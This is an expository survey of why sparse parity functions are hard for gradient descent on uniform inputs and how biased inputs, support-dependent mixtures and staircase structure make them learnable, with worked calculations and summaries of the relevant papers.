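# Learning sparse parities from biased inputs and ordered training data

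## Parity functions and why uniform inputs make them hard for gradient descent

A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs whether an even or odd number of certain bits are negative. It is one of the oldest test cases in the theory of machine learning. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made it central to their critique of early neural networks, and theorists still use it as an example of a function that is simple to write down but hard to learn. The learner is usually a neural network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its average error.

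When the input bits are uniformly random, the number of steps or samples gradient descent needs to learn a parity grows very quickly with the number of bits in the parity. It can need far fewer if training includes or begins with easier inputs. The proofs that parities are hard to learn from uniform inputs are among the few firm results on what gradient descent cannot learn, so it matters exactly what they assume and how far they apply to networks trained on structured data.

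An input x = (x₁, …, x_d) consists of d bits, each +1 or −1. The parity over a set S of positions, written χ_S(x), is the product of the bits at those positions. It is −1 if an odd number of those bits are negative and +1 otherwise. The set S is called the support, and its size k is the degree. A parity is sparse when k is much smaller than d. The learner receives inputs with their labels χ_S(x) and has to predict the labels of new inputs without being given S.

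Inputs are uniform when their bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. They are biased, with bias μ, when their bits are independent with a nonzero mean μ. Each bit is then +1 with probability (1+μ)/2, which is 0.9 when μ = 0.8. The Hamming weight of a d-bit input is its number of −1 bits, which clusters around d/2 for uniform inputs and around d/10 when μ = 0.8.

### Why every wrong guess looks equally wrong

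Suppose the input has three bits and S contains positions 1 and 3, so the label is x₁x₃. A learner that guesses x₁x₂ has one position right and one wrong.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label x₁x₃ | Guess x₁x₂ | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
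| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |

The guess matches the label on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than chance. The score doesn't reflect that position 1 was correct.

Under uniform inputs, two parities χ_S and χ_T with different supports S and T are orthogonal, meaning that E[χ_S(x)χ_T(x)] = 0. Each position i in both S and T contributes x_i² = 1 to the product, which leaves only the bits that lie in exactly one of the sets. The bits are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, and each of those averages is zero. When S and T coincide, the expectation is 1.

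With d = 100 and k = 5, there are 75,287,520 candidate supports. On uniform inputs, a guess that gets four of the five positions right scores exactly 50%, the same as a guess that gets none right, so a learner can't tell from the score that it is close until it has all five.

Forty random examples are almost certainly enough to identify S. A wrong candidate agrees with the label on each example half the time, so it agrees on all 40 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, and it is very unlikely that any of the 75 million wrong candidates does. The hard part is finding S without checking the candidates one by one.

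### From statistical queries to gradients

To turn this into a proof, theorists restrict the learner's access to the data. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model, in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can only request the average of some function of the labelled data, which an oracle answers up to a tolerance τ. Kearns and, in 1994, Avrim Blum and colleagues established the trade-off that governs this model. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) summarises it as a trade-off between the tolerance, the number of queries and the largest number of functions in the class that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Parities are the extreme case, since all of them are uncorrelated.

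A short argument shows why learning parities takes many queries. Let a query be any function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. Because the label y is always +1 or −1, φ splits into a part a(x) that ignores the label and a part y·b(x) that uses it. If the true support is S, the average of φ is E[a(x)] + E[b(x)χ_S(x)], and only the second term depends on S. Because parities are orthogonal under uniform inputs, the squares of E[b(x)χ_S(x)] sum to at most 1 over all possible supports. So at most 1/τ² supports can shift the average by more than τ. For all the others, the oracle may reply E[a(x)], and the learner cannot use this query to tell them apart.

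Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. At a tolerance of 0.01 that is 10,000 of the 75 million, so the learner may need about 7,500 queries to be sure of a five-bit support. For k = 10 the same calculation gives more than 1.7 billion. In general the count is the number of supports multiplied by τ², which theorists write as d^Ω(k), meaning d raised to at least some constant times k. A finer tolerance lowers the number of queries but raises the number of samples needed to estimate each average to within τ, which is on the order of 1/τ².

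A gradient is also an average over labelled data, so the argument carries over almost unchanged. For a network with output p(x) trained on squared error, the label enters the gradient only through the average of χ_S(x) times the derivative of p(x) with respect to the weights. This amounts to one query of the kind just described for each weight. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) makes this precise by bounding how much the gradient at fixed weights varies when the target is drawn at random from a class H of mutually uncorrelated functions. The variance is at most G²/|H|, where G² bounds the mean squared size of the output's derivative and |H| is the number of functions in the class. For all parities on d bits, |H| is 2^d. For the five-bit parities on 100 bits, the gradient typically varies by less than G/8,600 across targets. The bound holds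 for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider can loosen it only by increasing G.

They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, which was large enough to represent any parity. The neurons used the ReLU activation, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. With a support drawn at random from all subsets, accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and around d = 30 training no longer got beyond chance in reasonable time. A random subset of 30 positions contains about 15 of them, so these parities were dense rather than sparse.

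A computer with exact arithmetic could still, in principle, amplify a tiny signal, so the lower bounds need some limit on precision. Abbe and Sandon impose this limit through noisy gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient on a batch of m examples, clips its values to the range −A to A, moves the weights by the learning rate γ times the result, and adds random noise of variance σ² to every weight.

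Their proof compares two training runs, one on the true labels and one on labels from coin flips. The second run plainly learns nothing. If the noise covers the difference between the two gradients at every step, the two runs end in nearly the same distribution of weights, and the first has learned nothing either. How large the difference is depends on what Abbe and Sandon call cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the class. For degree-k parities it is one divided by the number of supports. The final accuracy is at most

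1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + cross-predictability)^(1/4),

where J adds up the gradient sizes, each times the learning rate, along the coin-flip run. J is at most γTA times the square root of the number of weights, for T steps.

At d = 100 and k = 5, the fourth root of the cross-predictability is about 0.011, so even with unlimited batches this bound is informative only while J/σ stays below about 47, which few realistic training runs would satisfy. The bound is much stronger when k grows with d, because the cross-predictability then shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in d. Gradient descent on full averages then fails as long as the number of weights, the number of steps, the learning rate, the range A and 1/σ all stay polynomial in d. For parities with a random support of any size, noisy gradient descent with fewer than 2^(d/10) steps stays within 2^(−d/10) of chance once d is large enough,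 even if the noise variance is as small as 2^(−d/10). *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) states that noisy gradient descent needs d^Ω(k) computation to learn degree-k parities, for any architecture and any starting weights.

### What the barrier does not cover

Parities are easy to learn for an algorithm that can look at individual examples. If we recode +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the label is the sum, modulo 2, of the bits in the support S. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns s_i, where s_i is 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. In the three-bit case above, the input (−1, +1, +1) has label −1, so s₁ = 1. The input (+1, −1, +1) has label +1, so s₂ = 0. The input (−1, −1, −1) has label +1, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even and s₃ must be 1. For any d, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations,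 can recover S from slightly more than d random examples, whatever the parity's degree.

Gaussian elimination breaks down as soon as some labels are wrong, because one false equation corrupts the whole solution. Learning sparse parities from noisy labels is a well-known open problem. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports the common belief that every algorithm needs d^Ω(k) computation, even when the share of wrong labels is very small. Michael Alekhnovich first conjectured this in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it. Label noise is different from the gradient noise in Abbe and Sandon's theorem, which defeats gradient descent even though the same amount of noise applied to the labels would flip practically none of them.

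Specially built neural networks can exploit single examples too. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch, possibly of one example. With m = 1, the bound above exceeds 1 and so does not rule out learning. Abbe and Sandon show that no proof could rule it out for every network. They construct a network whose initial weights make SGD, at one example per step, imitate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, including Gaussian elimination. This works because the gradient on one example retains the details of that example, whereas an average over many blends them. Nobody trains such networks in practice, but because they exist, a lower bound for SGD must restrict the architecture, the starting weights or the noise. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) wrote that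 no proof technique then existed for SGD without added noise, although they did not expect noiseless SGD to beat the noisy version on ordinary networks.

The barrier also does not rule out learning when the degree k is small and fixed, because d^k is then polynomial in d, though it can still be large. Barak and colleagues tested this with 10, 20 and 30 bits and degrees 2, 3 and 4, across 15 network configurations, three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, though the exponent increased on larger problems.

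Training error stayed at chance for a long time, then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that SGD was not searching blindly until it got lucky, although the curves look that way. None of a million runs succeeded early, whereas some blind searches would have, and the time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples SGD drew. Their explanation also resolves the apparent puzzle of how a gradient can find S at all when all wrong guesses look alike.

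A ReLU neuron is not itself a parity, so its gradient can help identify the bits in S. If one such neuron starts with all its weights at 1 and is trained to maximise the average product of its output and the label, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of χ_S(x)·x_i counted only over inputs whose bits have a non-negative sum. If i belongs to S, the bit x_i cancels and leaves a parity of degree k − 1. Otherwise, the product is a parity of degree k + 1. The condition that the sum is non-negative is a majority vote among the bits, which correlates slightly with both parities, but more with the one of degree k − 1. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap, and for the majority vote it is of order d^(−(k−1)/2).

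The gradient therefore pushes the relevant weights differently from the irrelevant ones, and this difference accumulates while the error is still 50%. Detecting the difference takes on the order of d^(k−1) samples. For d = 100 and k = 5, the difference is about one part in ten thousand, and detecting it takes about a hundred million samples, ignoring constants. As in the SQ trade-off, the learner needs few steps if each average is precise enough, but greater precision requires more samples. Barak and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for a full two-layer network. It requires batches of order d^k log d, an even degree and a particular set of starting weights of +1 and −1, and it does not explain the experiments with smaller batches and Gaussian starting weights.

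### One fixed parity, and the role of the starting weights

Later work brought theory closer to these experiments. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that subsequent analyses of two-layer networks showed that about d^(k−1) samples suffice for constant k, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the SQ lower bound. The case where the support contains all or nearly all of the bits remained open.

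The arguments so far do little to show that a single fixed parity is hard, because they concern classes of targets. A statistical-query (SQ) bound guarantees that each algorithm fails on some parity, and the variance and cross-predictability bounds describe an average over parities. This limitation matters less for sparse parities. If the starting weights treat all input positions alike, renaming the positions turns any support of size k into any other, so failure on a typical support implies failure on each. The full parity, over all d bits, is the only parity of its size, so there are no others to average over. An SQ learner can learn a class with one member without making any queries, because it can simply output that member. Yet networks struggle with the full parity in practice.

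Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent fails to learn a fixed parity of k out of d input bits in one standard setting. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons and Gaussian starting weights, and it trains by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise to maximise the average product of output and label. Such a network can represent the parity exactly with k + 1 neurons, so the failure is not due to a lack of capacity. Let n be the number of neurons, σ the size of the noise and T the number of steps. If d is at least 30 and k is at least 72 times the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T+1)), then with high probability the average product is below e^(−k/18) in absolute value after T steps. The probability that this bound fails is also exponentially small in k, unless T or the ratio of learning rate to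 noise is exponentially large.

The proof relies mainly on a new bound on the correlation between weighted majority votes and parities. When all the weights are equal, the correlation with a high-degree parity can be as large as about 1/√k, but Shoshani and Shamir show that for random Gaussian weights the mean squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). The gradient is therefore negligible for almost all likely starting weights, and training amounts to a random walk driven by the noise. Some weights do give a large gradient, such as those of a neuron with equal weights on exactly the bits of S, but a random walk is very unlikely to reach them in the time allowed.

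Because of its constants, the theorem applies only to parities over very many bits. With 2,000 input bits, 2,001 neurons, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps, it requires a degree of at least about 1,708, which the full parity meets with its degree of 2,000. A parity of degree k = 5 falls far short, and even if it qualified, the bound would be e^(−5/18), or about 0.76, which is weak. The result therefore closes the gap about fixed targets for high degrees but not for sparse parities. It also doesn't cover ordinary SGD. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir could prove a counterpart only for a single neuron.

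For the full parity, the choice of initial weights determines whether gradient descent succeeds. Abbe and colleagues start each hidden weight at +1 or −1 at random. Flipping the sign of some input bits changes the full parity by at most an overall sign, so every such neuron behaves like one with equal weights and has a correlation of order 1/√d with the target. With Gaussian weights, the correlation is exponentially small. Starting from the ±1 weights, a network with on the order of d⁴ ReLU neurons reaches perfect accuracy after a single step of gradient descent on the output layer. With Gaussian initial weights and the rest of the algorithm unchanged, accuracy stays exponentially close to chance for any subexponential number of neurons and steps. The same failure occurs for every parity of degree at least d/2.

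The advantage of starting from ±1 weights is also fragile. Adding Gaussian noise to them does no harm if its standard deviation is of order 1/d, but prevents learning if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. In experiments on 50 bits with three hidden layers, accuracy fell as the noise grew. Learning failed completely when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when a fraction of the ±1 weights were set to zero. Most practical networks start from continuous random weights, which puts them in the regime where learning fails. However, the proof of failure again covers only the loss that decreases as the average product of output and label increases.

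All of these lower bounds assume that the training inputs come from one fixed distribution, which is also the target distribution, on which the trained network is judged. For parities, that distribution is uniform. The cancellation that makes parities hard relies only on uniform bits having mean zero. If each bit has a nonzero mean μ instead, the expected product of the leftover bits is a power of μ, so a nearly correct guess no longer has the same correlation with the true parity as an entirely wrong one. The proofs also don't cover a trainer who can choose the inputs or their order.

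Most of the bounds also average over a class of targets, and the argument for applying them to one particular target assumed that the input positions are interchangeable. This holds for uniform bits and for independent bits with a common bias, but rarely for the pixels in an image or the words in a sentence, where some positions carry more information than others before training begins.

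## How biased inputs reveal the relevant bits, 2003 to 2022

When all input bits share the same nonzero mean, each bit in the support S correlates with the label and the other bits do not. A learner can then test the d bits one at a time instead of searching through sets of k bits. Researchers in computational learning theory had noticed a version of this by 2003. From 2020, researchers also used this property to give examples of problems that neural networks provably solve by gradient descent and simpler methods provably do not.

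### The covariance of one bit with the label

Suppose the bits are independent and all have mean μ, somewhere between 0 and 1. The covariance of bit x_i with the label is E[x_i χ_S(x)] − E[x_i]·E[χ_S(x)]. The second part is always μ · μ^k, or μ^(k+1). If i lies in S, then x_i² = 1 removes that bit from the product and leaves k − 1 others, so the first part is μ^(k−1). If i lies outside S, x_i joins the product as an extra bit, the first part is μ^(k+1), and the two parts cancel. So

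Cov(x_i, χ_S) = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) if i is in S, and 0 otherwise.

For a parity of degree 5 this gives the following values.

| Bias μ | Share of −1 bits | Covariance of a support bit with the label | Rough number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.0001 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.047 | 460 |
| 0.816 | 9% | 0.148 | 46 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 0.037 | 750 |

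The last column is one divided by the square of the covariance. With that many examples, the random error in the average is about as large as the covariance. Sorting all 100 bits correctly into relevant and irrelevant takes more examples, perhaps fifty times as many at μ = 0.5.

The covariance between a support bit and the label peaks where μ² = (k−1)/(k+1), which for k = 5 is μ = 0.816. It is smaller at lower bias because the other four support bits reverse the fifth's effect on the label more often, and smaller at higher bias because the bits hardly vary.

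The figure for μ = 0.98 is too conservative, because the average is less noisy when bits and labels are nearly always +1. With d = 100, about 37% of inputs then have exactly one −1 bit, and that bit belongs to S exactly when the label is −1. Each bit is −1 in only one of every hundred examples on average, so the learner still needs several hundred examples to see every bit turn negative.

Learning from inputs with bias μ takes about μ^(−2(k−1)) examples, compared with the d^(k−1) needed to learn from the Fourier gap on uniform inputs. Bias therefore helps only when μ is well above 1/√d. At d = 100, this threshold is 0.1, so a bias of 0.1 brings no gain.

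The covariance does not depend on the number of input bits, d. That number matters only because the learner has to estimate d averages accurately, which takes a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of d. The degree k matters a great deal. At μ = 0.5 and k = 20, the covariance is about 0.0000014 and the rough count is 490 billion examples. Cornacchia and Mossel observe that with a fixed bias, the computation grows linearly with d but exponentially with k, and that the exponential growth disappears if the bias depends on k. They set each bit to +1 with probability 1 − 1/k, so that μ = 1 − 2/k. For k = 20, this gives μ = 0.9, and the count drops to about 1,500.

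Unlike Gaussian elimination, this method still works when some labels are wrong. Flipping a share η of the labels at random multiplies every covariance by 1 − 2η. With 10% of labels wrong, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples.

The calculation extends to two whole parities. If S and T both have k members, the shared bits cancel in the product and 2k − 2|S∩T| bits remain, so

Cov(χ_S, χ_T) = μ^(2k − 2|S∩T|) − μ^(2k).

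Cornacchia and Mossel print the first exponent as 2k − |S∩T| in their introduction, which appears to be a slip. When T = S, the first term is the average of χ_S², which must be 1, but the printed exponent makes it μ^k.

With k = 5 and μ = 0.5, a guess that gets four of the five positions right matches the label on 62.5% of inputs, a guess with three right on 53.1%, and a guess with none right on 50.05%. Under uniform inputs, all three guesses would match on 50%.

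### Functions other than parities

The first results of this kind were about k-juntas, a larger class of functions that includes the parities of degree k. A k-junta is a function of d bits that depends, in any way, on only k of them. The AND and the majority vote of k bits are also k-juntas. Exhaustive search over the possible sets of relevant bits takes about d^k steps.

*Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) gave the first algorithm to beat exhaustive search by a polynomial factor on uniform inputs. The algorithm combines two methods. One looks for a small set of bits whose parity correlates with the label. The other writes the label as a sum, modulo 2, of ANDs of a few bits each, treats every such AND as a new variable, and applies Gaussian elimination. The first method fails on a pure parity, which the second learns easily. The paper proved that at least one of the two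 methods works for every junta, a function that depends on only k of the d input bits, in time of about d^(0.704k). For d = 100 and k = 5, that is roughly 11 million steps instead of 10 billion, ignoring factors in which the exponent of d does not depend on k.

Near the end of the paper they remark that other input distributions make the problem far easier. Let each bit have its own probability p_i of being true. For almost every choice of (p₁, …, p_d), every junta correlates with each of its relevant bits, so a learner can find those bits one by one in time polynomial in d and 2^k. This holds because the correlation between the label and a relevant bit is a nonzero polynomial in the probabilities, which vanishes only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many juntas and bits, so the union of these sets also has measure zero.

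The correlations can be nonzero but so small that the learner needs an enormous number of examples to detect them. The remark also covers only "almost every" distribution, so it gives no guarantee for distributions in which all the bits share one bias, which form a set of measure zero.

Using the same bias for every bit can fail for some juntas. Consider a label that is −1 when exactly one of three bits is −1, and +1 otherwise, and let each bit be −1 with probability 1/3, so that μ = 1/3. If the first bit is −1, the label is −1 when the other two are both +1, which has probability 4/9. If the first bit is +1, the label is −1 when exactly one of the other two is −1, which also has probability 4/9. Knowing the first bit alone therefore does not help predict the label, and by symmetry neither does knowing only the second or only the third. This function is easy on uniform inputs because the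 two probabilities are then 1/4 and 1/2.

Arpe and Mossel (2008), in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One*, handled such cases by letting the learner draw examples at several biases. With t biases, the factor d^k in the running time falls to d^(k/t). For d = 100 and k = 10, the factor is 10²⁰ with one bias, 10¹⁰ with two and 100 with ten.

Their proof uses the fact that the average label is a polynomial of degree at most k in the common bias μ. The first derivative of this polynomial is proportional to the sum of the covariances between the label and the single bits, a fact related to Russo's formula in probability theory. The s-th derivative is proportional to the sum, over all sets of s bits, of the correlation between the label and the product of the terms x_i − μ for the bits in the set.

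Suppose that at some bias the label is uncorrelated with every such product over one to s bits. Then the first s derivatives are all zero there, so that bias is a root of the first derivative with multiplicity at least s. The first derivative has degree at most k − 1, so it cannot have t such roots if s times t is at least k. So at one or more of the t biases, some such product over at most k/t bits (rounded up) correlates with the label, and the learner finds it by checking about d^(k/t) sets of bits.

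The average label of a parity is μ^k, and all k − 1 roots of its derivative, kμ^(k−1), are at μ = 0. So when all input bits share the same bias, parities are hard for this method only on uniform inputs, where they are as hard as any junta can be.

Using many biases increases the running time, which also contains a polynomial in 2^k and γ^(−k), where γ is the smallest gap between two biases. With ten biases between −1 and 1, γ is at most about 0.2, so for k = 10 the term γ^(−k) is already in the millions. The running time stays polynomial in d, but it grows faster than exponentially in k.

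The learner can estimate the biases from the inputs alone, so it does not need to know them in advance. Arpe and Mossel also show that if all input bits share the same bias, only finitely many values of that bias are bad for some junta for each k, so any other single value is enough. The result is not constructive and gives no usable bound on how the running time depends on k.

Their algorithm uses only averages over the data, so it is a statistical-query algorithm. Arpe and Mossel point out that the lower bound for such algorithms does not hold once the queries refer to more than one distribution. The learner is still passive, receiving independent random examples and never choosing an input. If it could choose inputs, juntas would be easy to learn by a simpler method, which Mossel and colleagues credit to Avrim Blum and Pat Langley. The learner would take two inputs with different labels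 and change one into the other a bit at a time. The label must flip at some step, and the bit changed at that step is relevant.

### A training distribution that depends on the support

None of this work involved neural networks until Daniely and Malach applied the idea to them in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), with a different aim. Most proofs that networks can learn something had covered only cases where a linear method would also succeed. Daniely and Malach wanted a problem on which a network trained by gradient descent beats every linear method, and parities were a natural candidate if gradient descent could be made to learn them.

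The parities have odd degree k, at least 3, and S is the set of k bits whose product is the label. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the bits outside S are uniform, but the bits in S are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. Because k is odd, the product of k equal bits is that same bit, so in this half each bit in S equals the label. Over the whole mixture, the average of x_i times the label is 1/2 for a bit in S and 0 for any other bit. This signal is very strong and doesn't weaken as k grows.

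The signal is strong because the input distribution depends on S. A learner could find S without the labels, because two bits in S agree on 75% of inputs, while any other pair agrees on 50%. Preparing such training data therefore requires already knowing S. The comparison with linear methods is still fair, since those methods receive the same inputs, but the result is weak evidence about what a trainer could achieve by choosing a distribution.

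The linear methods in question use fixed features. They pass the input through N functions chosen in advance and then learn only how to weight and add the results. Kernel methods fall into this class, and so does a network whose weights stay so close to their starting values that training is effectively linear. Daniely and Malach measure error by the hinge loss, which is 1 for a predictor that always outputs zero. They prove that when k is at most d/16, some support S leaves every predictor of this type with a loss of at least

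1/2 − √N · B / (2^k · √2),

where B bounds the size of the weights and the features take values between −1 and 1. A loss of 1/2 corresponds to a predictor that is perfect on the half that leaks and useless on the uniform half. To do better, the method needs a number of features or a size of weights that is exponential in k. Like a statistical query, each fixed feature can correlate noticeably with only a few of the possible parities.

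The network is not subject to this limit because training changes its features. It has one hidden layer, and training uses exact averages over the distribution. Daniely and Malach set the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so that it exactly cancels the hidden layer's starting weights on the first step, leaving only the gradient in each neuron. For a usable share of the neurons, at least about one in 14√k, this gradient is large and nearly equal on all the bits in S and close to zero on the rest. After one step, these neurons respond only to the sum of the bits in S.

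That sum determines the parity. For k = 3 it takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The label alternates as the sum falls, and a weighted combination of neurons that switch on at different values of the sum can reproduce this pattern. The remaining steps find this combination, while the hidden weights barely change.

The theorem establishes that the cost is polynomial, but at sizes far beyond any real network. With 2q neurons and T steps, the error is at most of the order of

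k¹⁰/q + k⁸/√q + qk/√d + k²√q/T.

Ignoring constants, the second term is small only if q exceeds k¹⁶, and the third is then small only if d exceeds k³⁴. For k = 3, that is more than 10¹⁶ input bits.

Daniely and Malach also ran an experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Models were given a strip of k random digits and had to determine whether their sum was odd or even. With one digit, a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons and several fixed-feature models did about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the fixed-feature models barely beat chance. This supports the claim that networks can do more than linear methods, but it doesn't test the special input distribution, because the digits were random and every digit in the strip was relevant.

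### A biased mixture that does not depend on the support

Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, removed the input distribution's dependence on the support S by using the same mixture for every S. An input is uniform with probability 1 − α, and with probability α its bits are independent with mean 1/2.

They again asked about linear methods, in particular the neural tangent kernel, a fixed-feature method that replaces a network with its linear approximation at the starting weights. Their question was whether gradient descent can succeed only where this kernel already does noticeably better than guessing.

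A model designed to give an exact answer has one trainable weight θ_i per input bit. While all the weights are close to zero, the output is roughly twice the weighted sum of the bits. Once some weights reach 3/d, the output is the product of exactly the bits with those weights. Training therefore only has to find the relevant bits, and a fixed module computes their parity.

One step of gradient descent from zero is enough to learn the parity. The uniform part of the mixture contributes nothing to the average of x_i times the label. The biased part makes that average α/2^(k−1) for a bit in S and α/2^(k+1), four times smaller, for any other bit. With a learning rate of 2^k/(αd), the step moves the weights on bits in S to 4/d and all the others to 1/d. An error of up to α/2^k in the gradient shifts each weight by at most 1/d, so the weights on S end at 3/d or more and the rest at 2/d or less.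 With these weights, the model outputs the correct parity on every input.

The required precision, α/2^k, is polynomial in d as long as k is at most about log d. No kernel of polynomial size can match this. Always outputting zero gives a squared loss of 1/2 under their definition, and a kernel with p features can, for some support, get no lower than

1/2 − α/2 − p/(2 × number of supports).

With 128 bits and degree 7 there are about 95 billion supports, so even a million features add almost nothing to the α/2 term. At α = 0.1, the kernel's loss stays at about 0.45, while gradient descent reaches 0. The kernel at the model's own starting point does beat guessing slightly, by at least α²/4^k, because single bits covary with the label. Malach and colleagues show that if a model outputs zero everywhere at the start and gradient descent succeeds, its tangent kernel must beat guessing by an amount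 at least polynomial in the precision of the gradients.

Because a model with a built-in parity module is not a typical network, the experiments also included an ordinary one with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, trained on 128 bits and a parity of degree 7. In results averaged over 20 runs at each setting, this network learned the parity when α was above zero. The theory does not cover this experiment, but the experiment makes it unlikely that the result depended on the special model.

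Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, point out that Malach and colleagues changed the target distribution along with the training distribution. The network is tested on the same mixture it trains on, so strictly speaking the result is about an easier problem, and the question of learning parities on uniform inputs remains open. The difference is slight when α is small. Uniform inputs make up 1 − α of the mixture, so a network that errs on a share ε of the mixture errs on at most ε/(1−α) of uniform inputs. The difference becomes serious when most of the training inputs are biased.

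### Staircases

The special models above explain how gradient descent finds the support, but not how an ordinary network then learns to compute the product of the support bits. This second step needs explaining because a sum of bits approximates a parity poorly. Work on staircase functions offers an explanation.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same network, with five layers of 40 neurons, on each of two functions of 30 uniform input bits. One was a single parity of degree 10. The other was a sum of ten parities, each adding one bit to the last: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, ending with the same degree-10 parity. The network learned the sum to vanishing error but made no progress on the single parity.

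The terms of the sum appeared in the network's output in order of degree, because each term makes the next easier to find. The network first learns x₁, which correlates with the target on its own. It can then find x₁x₂ easily, because only one bit is missing and there are at most d candidates for it.

Abbe and colleagues' proof uses neurons that square a weighted sum of their inputs. Squaring x₁ + x₂ gives 2 + 2x₁x₂, so one layer can turn two bits into their product, and the next layer can combine that product with x₃ in the same way. Trained layer by layer, such a network learns any function with the staircase property in polynomial time. The property requires that every term of degree 2 or more contains another term of the function with exactly one bit fewer. The time also depends on the number of terms and on how widely their coefficients vary. The paper uses standard SGD only in its experiments,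 not in the proof.

A biased parity is a staircase in disguise. To see this, write each bit as x_i = μ + z_i, where z_i is the deviation of the bit from its mean and so averages zero. For a parity of three bits,

x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + μ(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

Under the biased distribution, different products of the z_i are uncorrelated, so they serve the same role as parities do under uniform inputs. When μ = 0, only the last term is left, so a learner has no lower terms to start from. A positive μ adds all of them. Medvedev and colleagues describe the benefit of biased training inputs this way, and Abbe and colleagues count biased sparse parities as a special case of a more general form of their property.

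Gradient descent can then proceed in stages. First, the three single-bit terms give the weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ a consistent push that the other weights do not receive. This push is the covariance from the start of this section. Each z_i has variance 1 − μ², and multiplying by the coefficient μ² gives μ² − μ⁴, the formula for k = 3. Once a neuron has large weights on these three bits, its nonlinear response depends on their combinations, including the pairs. The network can now fit the pair terms by adjusting a few weights, without searching through all d(d−1)/2 pairs of input bits. It then fits the triple product in the same way.

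In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied two-layer networks trained by SGD on uniform inputs, in a regime with many neurons and small steps or large batches. They found that such a network can learn a function of a few bits from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ meets this condition, but z₁z₂z₃ alone does not. Any linear method needs on the order of d³ examples for either function. The sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ also meets the condition, because all four bits appear in their own terms before the last term combines them. A biased parity meets it for the same reason, since every support bit has its own term.

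Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to functions with missing steps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds at once, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjectured that training time grows as d raised to the leap or to 2, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. At d = 100, this gives about 10¹⁰ for a single parity of degree 5, which has leap 5, and about 10⁴ for a function with leap 1. They proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, under extra assumptions about how SGD runs. In that setting, the network finds the relevant inputs in sequence, with long plateaus between sudden improvements.

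These results are a good explanation of why networks can learn biased parities, but not quite a proof that they can. The theorems assume uniform or Gaussian inputs, for which the natural units are the original bits rather than the z_i. In the 2022 result, the merged-staircase condition is necessary but is sufficient only for generic coefficients. The known exceptions include functions that treat their relevant bits symmetrically, as a biased parity does. The direct evidence that ordinary networks learn biased parities comes from experiments such as that of Malach and colleagues.

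The expansion also shows how the bias divides the label's mean square among terms of each degree. For a parity of degree 5, the shares are as follows.

| Degree of the terms | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.816 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0% | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.5% | 32.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 8.8% | 32.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 39.6% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.4% |

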